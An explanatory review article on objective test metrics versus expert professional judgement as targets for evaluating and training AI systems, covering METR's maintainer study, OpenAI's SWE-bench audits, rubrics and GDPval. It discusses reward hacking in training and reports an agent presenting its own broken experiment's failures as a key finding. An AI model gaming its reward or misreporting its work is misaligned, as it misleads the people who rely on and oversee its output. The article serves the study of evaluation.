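# Expert judgement and objective metrics as targets for training AI in professional work

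## Two ways to say that professional work is good

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, plan research, and answer medical and legal questions, all of which people spend years learning to do. Developers need a way to judge whether this work is good, both to compare systems and to train new ones. They can use an automatic measure, such as the share of software tests that a program passes, or ask people who practise the profession, but the two methods often lead to different conclusions.

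*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a small example from jsonschema, an open-source C++ project. The program prints warnings from many places in its code, and the task is to route them all through one new function, LOG_WARNING, which adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to the standard error stream, the channel programs use for messages about problems. When a warning ran over several lines, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly called the function for only the first line and wrote the rest straight to the error stream. Users see the correct text, but the project's maintainer, who decides which changes enter the code, requires the whole message to go through the function and would send the change back.

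The maintainer's reason is that the patch works only as long as LOG_WARNING and the error stream lead to the same place. If someone later redirects LOG_WARNING to a log file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. Today the two versions produce identical output, so any test of that output that passes the maintainer's version also passes the patch.

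METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documents a similar case in its *Research Update* (2025). An AI agent wrote a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji, and the function passed all 26 test cases that the project's developers had written. A METR reviewer still judged the patch unfit to merge into the project. The agent had not added adequate tests or documentation, had broken the formatting rules and had not used the library's existing counting function. The reviewer estimated that the repairs would take fifteen minutes. METR (2026) later found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches from agents of 2024 and 2025.

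The share of tests passed is an *objective metric*, because a fixed procedure computes it and nobody exercises judgement at the time of scoring. The maintainer's verdict is an *expert preference*, a practitioner's judgement that one piece of work is better than another, or good enough to use. The gap between them also appears outside coding and in newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own daily work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

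### Grading a model and training it

A *target* is whatever developers train a model to score well on or use to select a model. The same target can be used for both.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare finished models. For example, SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a model solves a problem if its patch passes the project's tests. Companies routinely quoted their scores when they released models. OpenAI, which had created the Verified version in 2024, stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision partly to the tasks increasingly leaking into training data.

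The other place is training, where the model is called a *policy* because what matters is the rule by which it produces outputs. Given a request x, it generates an output y with some probability. The *reward* r(x, y) is the number that training pushes the policy to increase. In a typical round, the policy produces several answers to the same request, a program or another model scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the higher-scoring answers more probable. The next round starts with the adjusted policy.

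An error in the score does more damage in training a model than in grading a finished one. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and an error, r(x, y) = q(x, y) + e(x, y). When someone grades a finished model on thousands of outputs, errors with no common direction largely cancel. In training, a poor answer with a large enough positive error earns the same reward as a good answer with none, and the policy moves toward both. After many rounds, the policy produces overrated outputs more often, and the errors no longer cancel. When the reward rises in this way while quality stays flat or falls, researchers call it reward hacking.

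An early experiment on news summaries shows the effect. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) compared three versions of a model using ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. One version learned by imitating the references, another by reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward, and a third by a mixture of the two. On ROUGE-1, which counts single words, imitation alone scored 38.30, the mixture 39.87 and reinforcement learning alone 41.16. Human readers found the summaries from the highest-scoring version the least readable.

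Yet ROUGE was a decent benchmark. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) points out that ROUGE scores agree well with human judgements of which summarising *systems* are better. Across 2,500 individual summaries, however, the scores could hardly identify the ones that people liked. That is acceptable in a benchmark, which reports an average, but not in a reward, because the policy learns from the scores of individual outputs.

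### From shared words to professional rubrics

For years, the usual target in summarising and translation was overlap with a reference text. A document has many good summaries, but most of the large datasets contain only one reference per document, so a good summary loses points when its wording differs from the reference.

The next step was to learn the target from people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected more than 64,000 comparisons in which hired raters picked the better of two summaries of the same Reddit post. They then trained a reward model, a second model that predicts which summary a rater would prefer, and used its prediction as the reward for training the model that writes the summaries. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times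 as large that had only learned to imitate the references. Raters also judged summaries produced by optimising the learned reward to be better than those produced by optimising ROUGE.

For mathematics and code, developers could often do without raters during training. They used *verifiable rewards*, which a program can check by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running a patch's tests. This worked very well for reasoning, but most professional work, such as a letter of advice to a patient, has no answer key or test suite. Developers could still use reward models that learn from comparisons for such work. However, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that these models tend to rely on superficial features, such as the length of an answer, its formatting or the biases of particular raters.

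Researchers have therefore turned to rubrics, which are lists of written criteria, usually weighted, that a person or a model uses to grade a piece of work. The idea comes from educational testing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the spread of rubrics through AI research, and its examples show how much work they can take to write. For HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten for each. Experts in law and finance have written similar collections. Rubrics began as a way to evaluate work, and developers now also use them as rewards.

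The older targets are still in use. FrontierCode, the benchmark that contains the LOG_WARNING task, combines tests with a rubric. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a patch that fails any of the maintainer's essential criteria scores zero.

### Where judgement enters an objective score

Tests and expert verdicts are better seen as parts of one range than as two kinds of thing, though people often call the first objective and the second subjective. Gunjal and colleagues make this point formally by treating a verifiable reward as a rubric with one criterion, which a program can check. FrontierCode's criteria cover much of the range. Some consist of a shell command that must finish without an error. One runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, since a test that passes there has not detected the bug. Others limit how many lines or files a patch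 may change. At the far end of the range, a language model reads the patch and judges its style against a written instruction.

Even the simplest test depends on a judgement that somebody made before scoring began. METR gives the example of a function that applies an operation to each element of a list. The agent's version returned the list afterwards, while the human version returned nothing. The instructions did not specify which was right, and none of the six tests checked the return value, so both passed. OpenAI observes in a discussion of coding benchmarks that developers usually write tests to confirm one particular change, so tests can also reject a different solution that is just as good.

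*SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark on finding and fixing bugs, therefore had people review whether its hidden tests were fair, meaning that any reasonable fix would pass. At least three of four reviewers approved the tests for all 50 sampled bugs, and all four did so for 47. This is strong agreement, but the claim that the metric is fair still rests on carefully collected expert opinion.

Expert verdicts can themselves be tested. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined accepted changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Of 30 such changes, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests submitted with the change also passed on the old code, so they gave no evidence of a gain. Unlike in the LOG_WARNING case, where the maintainer knew something that a test of the output could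 not detect, timing the program here would have given the maintainers information that they did not get from reading the code.

### Reliability, validity and taste

Calling a verdict subjective can mean that raters disagree about it, that it doesn't track anything important, or that several answers are equally legitimate. One of these criticisms can apply to a target without the others. The summarising experiments of Stiennon and colleagues illustrate all three.

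*Reliability* is how much raters agree with each other, or with themselves on another day. When the hired raters and the researchers judged the same pairs of summaries, they chose the same one 77% of the time. The researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%, so agreement was well above chance, though the judges still differed about a quarter of the time.

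*Validity* is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. In an earlier project on learning from human feedback, raters favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source, so the model learned to copy. The raters considered the results good, but the researchers thought them fairly poor. More raters of the same kind would not have helped, because a group can agree perfectly and still be judging the wrong thing. A software test is almost perfectly reliable, since it ordinarily returns the same result every time, but this does not show that the test is valid.

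*Taste* is the part of a judgement on which competent people can disagree without anyone being wrong. For example, a longer summary covers more, while a shorter one is quicker to read, and Stiennon and colleagues call the balance between them an arbitrary decision. It affected their results because their models had learned to write longer summaries. Controlling for length reduced the preference for the models' summaries over the human references by about five percentage points, leaving it at around 65% for the larger model.

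Noise and taste are easy to confuse because both show up as disagreement. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the same projects had already merged, and we can't tell from that number alone whether the reviewers were inconsistent or held different standards from their predecessors. Averaging over more raters removes noise, but when raters differ in taste it produces a compromise that may suit nobody, and a model trained on the average doesn't learn that there was a choice between standards.

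### Three views of what the target should be

One school of thought favours measuring whatever can be measured. Tests are cheap, quick and reusable, and fatigue or a confident tone doesn't affect their results. Verifiable rewards have a strong record in mathematics and code. Tests can also measure some qualities that might seem to need an experienced reviewer. For example, running an agent's tests on the broken code helps show whether they are meaningful. The weakness of this view is that it leaves out qualities that are hard to test automatically, and METR gives documentation as an example. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) attributes part of the gap between benchmark scores and real work to benchmark-makers' preference for tasks that are easy to grade.

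Others would defer to practitioners. Lu and colleagues let more than twenty maintainers define what "mergeable" means in their own projects, and each spent over 40 hours per task turning that judgement into criteria. Hong and colleagues hold models to the standards they apply to their own staff. The argument is that practitioners have seen what happens to work after delivery and have tacit knowledge of it, meaning that they know more than they can write down. The objections are the cost, which Chen and colleagues call prohibitive, and that experts approve things that do not work.

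The remaining view is that a single target is a mistake wherever taste is involved. Both code libraries in METR's 2025 study are large and mature, with strict documentation and formatting rules that many other projects do not share, so a patch unfit for one could be acceptable elsewhere. Chen and colleagues describe systems based on this view. One asks the people affected by a piece of work what they care about and turns their answers into a rubric they can later revise. Another infers a personal rubric from a user's past interactions. But somebody still has to decide whose standards count, and which disagreements are matters of taste rather than errors.

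Much of the dispute between these views is empirical. For example, maintainers refuse some patches that pass the tests. If those patches would have caused more bugs and repair work than the accepted ones, the maintainers are detecting real problems, and a model should learn from their judgement. If the same maintainer would have accepted the same patch a week later, the tests are the better guide. If the maintainer of another project would have merged it for equally good reasons, the refusal is specific to one project, and a model should not learn it as a general rule.

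## Why work that passes the test can fail professional review

A benchmark score and a practitioner's verdict can disagree for at least five reasons. The metric may leave out a quality that the profession requires, or give credit for something practitioners care little about. The people who built the task may have removed information that anyone doing the job would have. The test may be wrong. The answers may have been in the model's training data. Some of these faults make a model look better than it is and others make it look worse, so nobody can correct a score without first finding out which faults affect it.

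### Qualities that the tests leave out

METR's maintainer study of March 2026 measured how often a project's own maintainers would reject code that passes the tests. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models, from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a tool for running tests. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR did not tell them where each patch came from.

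Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. Many of the rejected patches were close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

METR used the 68% as a yardstick. If maintainers would merge a share m of a model's attempts, then

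adjusted merge rate = m / 0.68

A model with a merge rate of 34% therefore scores 50%, and a model whose patches were merged as often as the human ones would score 100%. The test score needs no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

METR counted patches that failed the tests as refused, so the test score and the merge rate are both shares of all attempts. The average test score was 34.9 percentage points above the average merge rate. The adjustment divides the merge rate by 0.68, which narrows the gap to 24.2 points. These gaps imply that about 57.6% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 22.7%, or about 33.4% after the adjustment.

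The size of the gap is uncertain because the adjustment is based on only 47 human patches. A share of 68% in a sample that small has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's published standard error of 2.7 points doesn't include. The gap would still be about 16 points with a baseline of 55%, and it would grow to about 30 with a baseline of 81%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. That would make the baseline too high and the models look worse than they are.

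The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some patches had poor code quality, meaning that they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Many others had functional faults and either did not fix the reported problem or fixed it and broke something else. Tests are meant to catch such faults, but they cover only the cases their writers thought of, and a maintainer who knows the code can see others. Style therefore explains only part of the difference between the test results and the maintainers' decisions. METR had also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which would often be a reason to refuse a patch, so the comparison was lenient on the models in that respect.

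The mix of faults changed from model to model, and the test score alone shows little of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. The share of acceptable patches hardly rose with Claude Opus 4, though many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

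It is much clearer that the gap exists than that it is growing. The gap appears in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, that difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. In scikit-learn the gap was narrowing.

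METR also expressed the gap in terms of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. The benchmark's tasks vary too little in length for precise estimates, but METR considers the large difference between the two figures reliable.

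The study covers part of one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks that normally accompany a code review. Its newest model dates from 2025. The LOG_WARNING patch came from a more recent model, so this kind of failure still occurs, but one example cannot show whether the gap is still 24 points.

### Tasks without their surroundings

METR's agents had one attempt at each patch, while a human contributor normally gets comments from the maintainer and tries again. METR therefore does not treat its result as a limit on what the models can do. It thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems with code quality and project conventions.

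Coding benchmarks also remove context by taking their tasks from open-source projects, where contributors and maintainers often settle the details of a change in long exchanges. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the resulting problem description, merged code and tests do not always fit together as a self-contained task.

A problem from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, shows how a benchmark's task description can fail to match its tests. In one submission, a contributor fixed three separate faults in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The description given to the model in SWE-bench Verified covers only one fault, but the tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often repaired the fault they had read about and then failed the tests for the other two. In this case the missing context makes the model look worse, because a maintainer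 who had asked for only that one repair might well have accepted it.

Epoch AI's tests on its own work included much of what benchmarks leave out. They began with *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks that people at Epoch had done, and the agents failed all three. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the larger test that followed in October 2026. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about the same background as a new employee, had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt at each task without human help.

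Hong and colleagues graded the results against rubrics describing what they expect of their staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, but every task would have been sent back for revision or refused if an employee had submitted it.

The missing 35% was often the harder part of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A check that the experiment ran and produced numbers would have passed. Only someone who asked why so many answers were missing would notice the mistake. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart so crowded that it communicated little, while Epoch's own designer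 made a clean, simple one.

Partial credit can hide such failures, because a model can earn points on the easy criteria and still deliver something that nobody can use. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a stricter measure, the Remote Labor Index, which is the share of freelance projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. Projects that fall short of that standard get no partial credit.

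Epoch's choice of tasks has the opposite effect. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an organisation drops each task once a model can do it, the average covers only the work that is still difficult and understates how much of the whole job models can do.

None of the six models that Hong tested in November met the employee standard either. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That score was a record for the index, but the model was still not good enough for Epoch's own work.

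In October the two leading models were close on both the index and the rubric grades. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart, and both scored 65% on Epoch's tasks. But the index compares models with each other and does not show how far any of them is from an employer's standard. Epoch's test is noisy because it has only 11 tasks and one attempt at each, so a single botched task can move a model's average by several points.

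### Credit for the wrong things

In most of the cases so far, the metric missed something practitioners wanted. A metric can also measure a real quality accurately but predict practitioners' verdicts badly, because that quality has little influence on their judgement. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examined this for systems that search the scientific literature and write long, cited reports.

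The ScholarQA-CS2 benchmark uses a language model to grade each report on four measures, then averages the results. *Coverage* (called "answer recall" in the benchmark) is the share of expected points that the report includes. *Relevance* is the share of paragraphs that address the question. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to, and *citation recall* is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

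Five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, read three reports per question and ranked them by overall quality, with ties allowed. Hwang and colleagues first assigned questions at random. In one smaller round the experts chose questions close to their own field, and in another they wrote questions on topics they knew intimately. Hwang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs, and the table shows the percentage of pairs on which each measure agreed with the expert.

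| Measure | Random questions | Random questions, only pairs on which the experts agreed | Questions near the expert's field | Questions the expert wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 51.6 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 57.3 |
| Coverage | 47.3 | 54.3 | 25.0 | 25.3 |
| Relevance | 34.5 | 35.2 | 31.7 | 22.7 |
| Citation precision | 42.3 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 49.3 |
| Citation recall | 41.9 | 58.4 | 43.3 | 49.3 |

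The average of all four measures did best in every column. Among the single measures, coverage came first on random questions, but the two citation measures clearly beat it when the questions matched the experts' knowledge. Relevance did badly throughout. A report could earn full marks for relevance without being good, since it needs only two paragraphs that stay on the subject.

Random guessing would agree with the experts less than half the time, because a tie was a possible verdict. The experts agreed with each other on only 55.0% of the random pairs, so the four measures, which averaged 51.6%, predicted an expert's verdict almost as well as another expert would.

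Hwang and colleagues also had the experts rate each quality separately. On the questions near their fields, the coverage score matched the experts' coverage ratings on 58.3% of pairs and their overall rankings on 25.0%. The metric measured coverage tolerably well, but coverage did not decide which report the experts preferred. A developer who saw only the 25.0% figure might have tried to improve the coverage score, which would not have helped much.

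The citation measures may have succeeded partly because of the procedure. In the two smaller rounds, the experts checked the citations for five to eight claims in each report just before ranking the reports, which could have led them to give citations more weight. These rounds also had only 60 and 75 pairs.

The benchmark agreed with the experts somewhat more closely on whole systems than on individual reports. Hwang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. It was 0.40 for the ranking of six systems and 0.25 for individual reports. Leaving out one system, Elicit, raised the figure for systems to 0.70, which shows how much a single mismatch can change the result when there are only six. The experts consistently rated Elicit's reports lower than the benchmark did, and Hwang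 and colleagues suspected that their own reformatting of those reports was partly to blame.

This problem has the longest history in machine translation, where the standard score for many years was BLEU, an overlap score like ROUGE. A translation that leaves out a "not" can reverse the meaning and still keep most of its points, because only one word has changed. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in the output of leading systems from WMT, an annual translation contest. The translators could see the whole document, and a major error counted five times as much as a minor one. They rated human translations clearly above machine output, and their ranking of the systems was quite different from that of the contest's crowd workers.

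Some automatic metrics that use a trained language model to compare meaning agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did. Replacing a poor metric with human judgement may therefore not help, depending on who the judges are. The organisers of the 2022 WMT metrics contest advised researchers to stop using BLEU and adopt these learned metrics. In the 2025 contest, large language models did well at ranking whole translation systems, while established metrics that use a reference translation were better at scoring individual segments. Better metrics have narrowed the old gap, but judging systems and judging single texts still produce different results, as they did with ROUGE.

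### Tests that reject good work

When a model fails a test, the test may be at fault. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

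In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In one, the task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs so that the diagrams include type hints, which are notes stating what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function named get_annotation, but that name does not appear in the description. A working solution that gives the function another name fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description had left out, as in the SymPy case, and the rest had other faults.

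OpenAI chose these problems because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of those 82 would score about 84%. The best published result at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room for a better model to score higher.

METR had found far fewer unfair tests. Its maintainers reviewed failed patches from 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because one in 27 is compatible with a true share of almost one in five, and OpenAI had searched among the problems where faulty tests were most likely. In its main analysis, METR assumed that every patch that failed the tests deserved to fail. Its results changed little when it corrected for the one exception, but that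 correction relies on the same small sample.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In eight months the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. Human engineers also reviewed them, five to a task, and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

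Some tests were too strict or enforced requirements that the description omitted, and some descriptions pointed the model toward the wrong behaviour. Other tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this last fault as the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the review agents chose it in 4.1%. The engineers were thus more likely than the agents to notice that a test was too easy. METR's maintainers kept finding the same kind of fault in patches that had passed.

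If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score about 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed some broken tasks, whether because the tests were lenient, because it guessed an unstated requirement or because it already knew the answer.

### Answers seen in training

When a benchmark uses public code, it is hard to rule out that a model has already seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified draws on popular open-source projects that many developers also use to train their models. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, require a new parameter called edit_only, which is not explicitly requested in the task description. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had introduced such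 a parameter around version 4.1, and then added it.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task and its solution, and 15 turns to vary its approach. A separate model judged how much the answers revealed, and OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. All three models revealed details of at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the problem and its fix, including the exact line numbers.

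Unfair tests and contamination can together rank a weaker programmer above a better one, so their effects don't simply cancel out. A test that requires a function name missing from the description lowers the score of a model that has to work from that description, while a model that has memorised the original fix can supply the name and pass. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, and concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected this exposure.

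The same comparison between benchmarks shows that removing one fault can leave others. OpenAI's probes found much less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from it, but the later audit found that nearly a third of its tasks were broken. OpenAI now hopes for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, rather than ones extracted from old projects by a program. It had already pointed to GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results, as a model, while acknowledging that this approach takes far more resources than running a test suite.

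## How professional judgement is collected

Suppose an AI system drafts two letters telling a client how to contest a dismissal. One is clear and well laid out but gives the wrong deadline for filing the claim, while the other is clumsy but gives the right one. A lawyer could pick the better letter, score each one, decide whether either is fit to send, correct them, explain their faults, or check them against a list of requirements.

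Asking lawyers which of two letters they prefer can favour a different letter than timing how long they take to edit each one. Suppose one letter is clumsy but accurate, and the other is polished but gives a wrong date that could cause a client who relied on it to lose the claim. Most lawyers would pick the clumsy letter, but it may need an hour of rewriting, while the polished one needs only a new date. Training a model on the lawyers' picks would therefore push it toward the clumsy letter, and training it to reduce editing time would push it toward the polished one.

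### Picking the better of two

In a pairwise comparison, the expert reads the request and two pieces of work and says which is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. The expert needs only a preference between the two, not a general standard of good work. However, the resulting data show which piece the expert preferred, but not by how much or whether either was fit to use.

The number of possible comparisons also grows quickly with the number of texts. Ten letters make 45 pairs, so researchers often collect comparisons for only some of them or ask for rankings. An expert who reads and ranks four letters supplies six comparisons.

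A common way to turn these verdicts into scores is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each piece of work a score and sets the probability that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here a and b are the scores of A and B, and exp(a) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power a. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. The odds of A winning are exp(a − b) to 1, so only the difference between the scores matters, and we can set any one score to zero.

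Suppose lawyers compare letters A, B and C, with 30 comparisons for each pair and no ties. They prefer A to B 20 times and B to C 20 times. The odds are 2 to 1 in both cases, so the gap between the scores in each pair is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. If C's score is set to zero, B scores 0.69 and A scores 1.39. The model then predicts odds of 4 to 1 for A against C, or 24 wins in 30. If the lawyers chose A over C 24 times, the scores reproduce all three results exactly.

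Real counts rarely fit so well. If A beat C only 18 times, no set of scores could reproduce all three results. The usual method, maximum likelihood, finds the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable, which here are 0.73 for A, 0.37 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Wins for the first letter | Wins the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20 | 17.7 |
| B against C | 20 | 17.7 |
| A against C | 18 | 20.3 |

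The model assumes that all the verdicts reflect a single scale of quality. Suppose the lawyers compare each pair of letters 30 times, and A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times and C beats A 20 times. This can happen if A is more accurate than B, B is clearer than C, and C is more complete than A, and the lawyers attend to whichever difference stands out in each pair. Every letter then has 30 wins, so all three get the same score and the model predicts an even split for every pair, although the lawyers favoured one letter 20 to 10 in each.

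The basic model also assumes that all raters share the same scale. If half of them always prefer short letters and the other half always prefer long ones, both kinds get the same score, and you can't tell from the scores that anyone had a preference. A large gap between scores doesn't always mean a large difference in quality. If two contracts are identical except for one typing error, nearly every lawyer will choose the clean copy, and the model will give the two contracts very different scores.

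### GDPval

The benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses comparison in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of United States GDP. Within each sector, *GDPval* includes the occupations that people do mostly on a computer and that earn the most in total wages.

For *GDPval*, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a human expert's finished work. One example on the conference poster comes from a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The task is to write instructions for staff on entering reservations, as a branded PDF with screenshots. Humans reviewed every task at least three times, and five times on average.

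OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and used them for grading. An expert in the occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The expert ranked the pieces of work and explained the ranking in writing. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert ranked its work above the human professional's. GDPval often includes ties in this figure, according to Epoch AI's description of the benchmark.

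The method is expensive because it takes so much expert time. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The average comparison took over an hour, so testing one model takes about 2,000 hours of professional time or more. The first time experts graded a task, they needed 109 minutes on average, which would cost about $86 at median wages. Doing the task took a professional 404 minutes.

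Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to estimate how much a professional would save by letting a model try first. The professional reviews the model's work and does the whole job again if it is worse than a human's. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time a human needs for the task, and w the model's win rate without ties. GPT-5 won 39.0% of its comparisons, which brings the expected time down to about 360 minutes, 1.12 times as fast as working alone. Review takes up 109 of those minutes. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, the professional would have finished sooner without the model.

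Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, and an automatic grader that OpenAI built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time. A tie from one grader and a win from the other counts as half an agreement in both figures. Two graders choosing at random would score 50% if they chose between win and loss, and 56% if they could also choose a tie, so the experts beat chance by 15 to 21 percentage points. The automatic grader agreed with the experts least on work from OpenAI's own stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

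Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the 2025 results, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on presentation, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude led on every file type except plain text, although the occupations that produce plain text also tend to differ from the others.

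A further experiment shows how much presentation can matter. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a long prompt, mostly about formatting, with instructions to turn its documents into images and inspect every page. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. In the same prompt, they also asked GPT-5 to check that it had followed the instructions, and they improved the set-up in other ways, including having a GPT-5 judge choose the best of four attempts. Formatting may therefore not explain the whole rise in win rate.

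The 2025 scores are out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. OpenAI published no GDPval result for the later GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on that model's test scores.

A model can match one professional's version of a task without meeting an employer's standard, so a score of 85% is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that even newer models fell short of what it expects of an employee. GDPval also supplies the full context in the request and leaves out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge or on talking to other people. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble inferring the missing context.

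OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that business use of the company's strongest models grew faster in the types of department where GDPval scores had improved more. The correlation across 19 types of department was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). A correlation of that size could easily arise by chance in so small a sample.

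### Ratings

An expert can also rate each piece of work with a number, for instance from 1 to 5. The expert then makes ten ratings for ten letters instead of up to 45 comparisons, and low ratings for two letters show that neither is good. But raters use the numbers differently. One lawyer's 3 may be another's 4, and many raters rarely use the bottom of the scale.

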